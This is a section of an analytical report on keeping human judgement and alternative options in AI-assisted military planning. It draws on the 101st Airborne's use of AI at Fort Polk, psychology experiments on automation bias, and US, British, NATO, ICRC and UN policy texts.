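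## Staff procedures and official rules that keep options open

Even when software produces several different plans, the staff decides whether to consider them. A headquarters can protect that choice with rules on who drafts plans, when planners use the software and who checks its output. Psychologists have tested some of these measures, mostly on civilians, and at least one American brigade has used several of them in the field.

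### The 101st Airborne brigade at Fort Polk

The 3rd Brigade of the U.S. Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI tools during a large field exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff describe the exercise in the Modern War Institute account that also includes the executive officer's list of difficult questions.

One tool extracted tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines from the division's order. Within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. A second tool drafted the mission analysis for officers to correct.

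Officers then developed the courses of action (COAs) by hand. The plans officer worked at the map with the commander and the operations officer, using the terrain, the enemy's positions and the commander's intent. At this stage a headquarters decides where to concentrate its forces, what the reserve will do and how much risk to accept. The captains think these decisions take tactical imagination and a sense of the commander's attitude to risk. The brigade also kept AI out of decisions to fire and the signing of orders, because the captains regard command responsibility as the reason officers hold commissions.

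The staff went back to using AI once it had a concept. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. A program transcribed the talk, and 30 minutes later another had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. AI tools also drafted the timelines and coordination tables, which a staff otherwise has to rewrite each time the plan changes.

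The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Under an Army rule, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. An order that takes 23 hours to produce meets this rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the mission arrives.

The captains write that this was much faster than most brigades, but they give no figure for other brigades. The rotation had no comparison group, so the speed could have come from the tools, a capable staff or both. They also do not report how many COAs the officers built for each mission or how much the COAs differed. The rotation shows that a staff can use AI heavily and still write its own plans, but it does not show that those plans were better or more varied.

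The tools made mistakes that looked like finished work. They gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark an advance), invented names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not treat the output as already checked. The account omits how many errors there were and how long the checking took, and it could not include any errors that everyone missed.

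Building courses of action by hand may also protect a staff less than it seems to, because AI had already helped define the problem. If the extraction tool misses an implied task, such as keeping the ford open for supply trucks, every hand-drawn plan may leave the ford unguarded. Officers did validate the tool's list, but it is easier to correct an entry than to notice a missing one. One officer could read the original order and write a separate list before opening the tool's version.

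The captains recommend that, before an operation begins, units write down what AI may not author and name a person to validate each type of document. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that does not adopt it. They also want staffs to rehearse without the tools, which ran on an unclassified network with a reliable connection that a brigade in combat might not have.

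### Drafting plans before opening the tool

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have planners draft their own plans before they see the tool's. In the river example, five planners could each spend twenty minutes sketching a crossing on a separate map before anyone opens the planning tool. If one of them sketches the ford, the staff already has that option when the tool proposes the southern bridge eight times.

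The evidence described earlier is mixed. In the airline experiment, pilots who had to sketch their own routes explored more alternatives than the others on the first flight, but fewer than those with automatic suggestions on the third. In the experiment with misleading numbers, studying the information first reduced the number's influence but did not remove it.

A headquarters that wants independent plans has to ask its staff for written drafts as well as make them wait to use a model, since the War College team turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed.

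The main drawback is the time planners must spend. They also have to work separately so they don't anchor on one another's ideas. An officer who has spent twenty minutes on a plan may defend it against a better one from the software.

### Judging before seeing the machine's confidence

Talbert proposes a related step for analysts, in which the software would show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgement. An analyst who sees "withdrawal" without a score of "82 per cent" has to look at the drone footage to decide how convincing the explanation is.

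This only partly prevents anchoring, because the analyst still sees the word "withdrawal" first. A stricter version would hide the recommendation as well. Talbert also warns that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will approve by default. He wants questioning to be as easy as approval, with quick access to the underlying evidence.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these steps than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a headquarters should expect complaints.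 The steps also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought than to those who do not.

Recording a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice can have a drawback. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

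An example shows when it helps for an officer to keep their own answer after a program disagrees. Suppose an officer answers 100 yes-or-no questions about enemy vehicles and gets 70 right without help. A program answers the same questions, and the officer then switches to its answer in either 80 or 40 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

| | Program gets 80 right | Program gets 60 right |
|---|---|---|
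| Cases where only the program is right | 20 | 15 |
| Cases where only the officer is right | 10 | 25 |
| Officer's final score, following the program in 80% of disagreements | 78 | 62 |
| Officer's final score, following the program in 40% of disagreements | 74 | 66 |

A step that lowers the officer's trust in the program in every case leads to four fewer right answers if the program is the better judge, and four more if the officer is. The staff may not know which is better, especially after the enemy changes its habits. A step that leads people to examine the evidence is more useful, because they can then reject the program's bad advice and keep the good.

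The drawback matters less for courses of action than for yes-or-no questions. A staff that disagrees with the software's plan can keep both plans as options and compare them in the wargame.

### Questions and devil's advocates

Staff can use a machine to generate questions about a plan instead of the plan itself. For example, the executive officer's tool at Fort Polk produced a question about where the brigade would be most vulnerable while passing through another unit's lines. In the earlier study of creative work, people's ideas became more alike with an assistant that made suggestions, but not with one that asked questions.

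The questions take up meeting time, since somebody has to discard the irrelevant ones and the staff has to answer the rest. A question about the bridge attack also does not lead the staff to consider the ford unless an officer thinks of it while answering. If many brigades use the same model, they may all prepare for the same few problems.

A red team, a group that argues against the staff's view, can protect against a narrowed interpretation. At the river, one officer would have to make the best case that the thirty vehicles are moving to the wood to attack the brigade's flank. The officer would then name something that should be visible if this is true, such as fresh tracks at the edge of the trees, and ask for a drone to check. This takes up the time of an experienced officer whom the staff could use elsewhere.

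Experiments with civilians give some support to assigned opposition. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared student groups that worked by consensus with groups that used a devil's advocate or a debate between opposing plans. Both forms of opposition produced better recommendations and assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together, which matters for a staff that has to work together for weeks.

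Sincere disagreement seems to work better than an assigned devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that people produced more and better solutions after facing someone who really disagreed with them than after facing a devil's advocate. A commander can therefore ask whether any officer already disagrees before assigning someone the role.

A language model can also play devil's advocate. In a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups received a recommendation from one program and arguments against it from a language model. The results suggested that the arguments could help groups judge when to follow the recommendation. A model would cost a headquarters less than an experienced officer, but it may overlook the same things as the staff, as happened when neither GPT-4o nor the students mentioned Taiwan.

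A formal method can also fail. Intelligence services teach the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested it in 2019 on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom used it. The evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour one's first explanation was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgements less consistent. The trained analysts also skipped some of its steps. A headquarters that adopts the method would therefore need to check whether its analysts follow it and whether it helps them.

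### Stated reasons and second approvers

Talbert wants whoever authorises a strike to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. If nobody can give a plain reason, the strike waits. The reason should be one that others can check, such as "It is the only fuel depot on the road, and no civilian has entered since noon", rather than "The system scored it 0.91".

The closest evidence is a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment supports making people answerable, but it did not test the one-sentence rule. Talbert accepts that the rule could become a ritual, and a tired officer could also have a language model write the sentence.

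A more useful question about a course of action (COA) would be why the commander rejected the next best plan that takes a different approach. A commander who has seen only three plans for a northern attack could not answer, which would show, before the order went out, that options were missing.

Talbert also proposes that the person who finds a target with AI should not be the person who authorises the attack. American practice for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during an operation, already separates the two roles. Units too small to do this could use a short break or a second check instead. Talbert acknowledges that the rule requires more people and adds delay.

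A second approver helps only if they can catch mistakes that the first misses. If two officers each miss one error in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent of errors. If the second officer reads the same screen and trusts the same label, the figure could stay close to 20 per cent. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events that the automation had not flagged. The second approver should therefore start from different evidence, such as the original footage.

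### Training on failures and CSET's criteria

In the crew experiment, training that warned people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed something because no alarm sounded. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried a more practical method in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced rare failures of the decision aid during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, although the training did not eliminate the risk.

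Nothing on the screen prompts staffs to look for an option the software has left out, so training that only shows them wrong answers may leave them unprepared. An instructor could also delete a good plan from the software's list and see whether the staff notices. This takes exercise time and the work of building realistic failures, which need updating whenever the software changes.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends deciding first whether a headquarters should use a tool at all. Under its framework, that decision depends on whether the tool has a clear scope, whether the training data support its conclusions, and what people and the machine can do together in that setting. Commanders should then set when, where and in what context staffs may use the tool, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

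CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. By that standard, the brigade at the river could let a program calculate fuel for each crossing, but not infer the enemy's intentions once radio silence has become routine.

Operators should learn the capabilities and limits of their tools, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam for their role. CSET also wants units to renew their certification regularly and to appoint a responsible AI officer who records system flaws and user mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. These records could show that a planner often omits a certain kind of plan, but only if someone records omissions as flaws.

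### What American policy requires

If an official rule requires only that a person make the decision, a commander can comply by approving the one plan on the screen. A rule can instead require that the commander see alternatives before deciding.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive does not require a weapon to present its user with other targets or courses of action.

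The directive is also limited to weapon systems, so a program that only suggests plans would normally fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring some decision support software under the directive, though a tool that only chooses a river crossing might still be exempt.

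On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the pending update should tighten the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Congress may also add rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

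In April 2026 the department approved an unreleased revision of its targeting doctrine that moves towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed a copy. According to the report, the document describes current practice as a person starting each action, foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The document also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions that AI has influenced, but does not supply any.

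A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement covers who makes the decision, but not how many options the software removes first.

### British, NATO and Red Cross texts

Britain's JSP 936, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets out how defence organisations should apply five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the responsibility principle, the means of human control should be clearly defined, and under the understanding principle, the relevant people should understand a system and its outputs. An official could cite the understanding principle to demand a list of rejected plans, although it does not require one.

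NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, has six principles of responsible use. They include human responsibility, explainability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles also do not specify what a commander must see.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made more detailed proposals for decision support systems. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, contains sixteen recommendations. They include several of the procedures that staffs could use:

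- Software should let users challenge its output without overwhelming them with information.
- Users should check its output against all other intelligence reasonably available, and never base a legal assessment on the output alone.
- Training should cover the software's weaknesses and automation bias.
- Developers should test it against an enemy's likely deceptions, and tell users about the limits of those tests.
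- Armed forces should consider slowing down at certain points, which the ICRC calls "tactical patience".
- Users should review how the software performed after each operation, and stop using it until engineers have fixed any serious problem.

None of the sixteen requires software to present alternative plans. A right to challenge the output helps an officer who suspects a mistake, but one who has never seen the ford plan has no particular reason to challenge the bridge plan. Cross-checking against other intelligence could recover a missing explanation of the enemy's actions.

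The law of war comes closer to requiring commanders to consider alternatives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker who can choose between several objectives with a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Commanders must therefore compare the choices they have, but the rule does not specify how thoroughly their software must search for others. The ICRC stresses that people, not machines, have to comply with the law.

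### Resolution 79/239 and what followed

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (Resolution 79/239, 2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It encourages states to hold discussions and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views. Human judgement and control appear only in the preamble, which mentions the need for safeguards "over the use of force". The numbered paragraphs do not require a human decision, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

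The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the replies that June and catalogued existing and proposed rules. In December 2025, the United Nations reported, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, voting 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation feared a first step towards global governance.

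UN members held exchanges on military AI from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants heard about the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran that year, and about software that recommends courses of action. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia opposed any binding measure.

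On 30 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The committee sends its drafts to the full Assembly for a final vote. The UN also announced a new initiative on military AI that month, according to ABC News (2026, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*).

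### A requirement that already exists

The strongest requirement for alternatives appears in ordinary planning doctrine, which staffs followed long before they used AI.

| Text | Does it require human judgement or control? | Does it require alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, over the use of force | No |
| U.S. targeting doctrine (April 2026) | It foresees AI starting actions while people monitor | Unpublished, and Bloomberg's report mentions no such rule |
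| UK JSP 936 | Yes, as part of human responsibility | Not in its five principles |
| NATO's AI principles | Yes, as part of human responsibility | No |
| Resolution 79/239 | Only as a need mentioned in the preamble | No |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes, where decisions put people at risk | No, but users must be able to challenge the output |
| NATO and U.S. Army planning doctrine | Yes, the commander chooses the plan | Yes, plans must differ from one another |

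If staffs applied the test of distinguishability to software, three versions of the northern attack would count as one plan.

The test has gaps when a program supplies the plans. It has no measure that software could apply, and it covers only the plans the staff puts forward, not those a program deletes beforehand. NATO's emergency exception also allows a single plan, and emergencies are when commanders are most likely to rely on software.

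An addition to existing doctrine might be enough to close these gaps. It could require planning software to show at least one plan from each approach it has found, and to list the plans that narrowly failed to meet a limit. Talbert proposed a similar rule for interpretations, under which doctrine would specify when software must show competing explanations. He expected decisions on doctrine and purchases in the 12 to 18 months after January 2026 to settle how people work with these systems, which leaves until about the middle of 2027 to add such rules.

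### The cost in speed

The main objection to all these steps is that an enemy may act while the staff is still drafting, arguing or explaining. An army that finds a target first can still lose the chance to hit it, and a sound plan can fail because it arrives late. The captains at Fort Polk note that Russian and Chinese forces have also made AI a priority for command and control. If they adopt it faster or more effectively, they could remove the advantage in tempo the brigade gained.

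These procedures take up a larger share of the available time when a decision must be made quickly. If planners spend 30 minutes on their own drafts in a 23-hour planning cycle, they use about 2 per cent of it. A spoken reason that takes 15 seconds uses 8 per cent of the three minutes an air crew might have for each problem. It would have used a quarter of the one minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

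Whether an extra check justifies the delay also depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose a sound plan has a 60 per cent chance of success, one plan in ten has a fatal flaw, and the delay lowers a sound plan's chance to 57 per cent. Without the check, the overall chance of success is 54 per cent. If the check finds and repairs every flaw, the chance rises to 57 per cent. If it finds and repairs only half of them, the chance stays at about 54 per cent. The Fort Polk account does not give enough information to estimate these numbers for a real staff.

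Talbert replies that commanders should add delay only where a decision has irreversible consequences, and let other steps run at machine speed. He places the most deliberate steps in strategic strikes, where escalation and legality matter most, and accepts that some must be given up in missile defence or against drone swarms, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. At the river, the brigade could let software send a drone to the wood at once, since it can call the drone back, but it should take longer to decide whether to send half its troops across the bridge.

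Talbert's rule works well for most planning decisions, but it doesn't make clear what a missile defence crew should do when it has one minute to decide and a mistake would kill friendly airmen. The Patriot shootings, which he uses as an example, were both urgent and irreversible.

When crews have little time to decide, commanders can do the slow thinking in advance. Before the war, officers could have narrowed the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to match the ones Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry thought they should. That would have taken no time from the crew. Keeping launchers on standby, as Patriot crews did after the Tornado's loss, delays the response to a real attack, and it did not save the F-18.

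AI can also free up some of the time these procedures take. The captains at Fort Polk valued the hours saved on paperwork because the commander and staff could spend them on understanding the problem and weighing risks. A brigade would have to protect those hours, because a higher headquarters that sees orders arriving sooner may set an earlier deadline.
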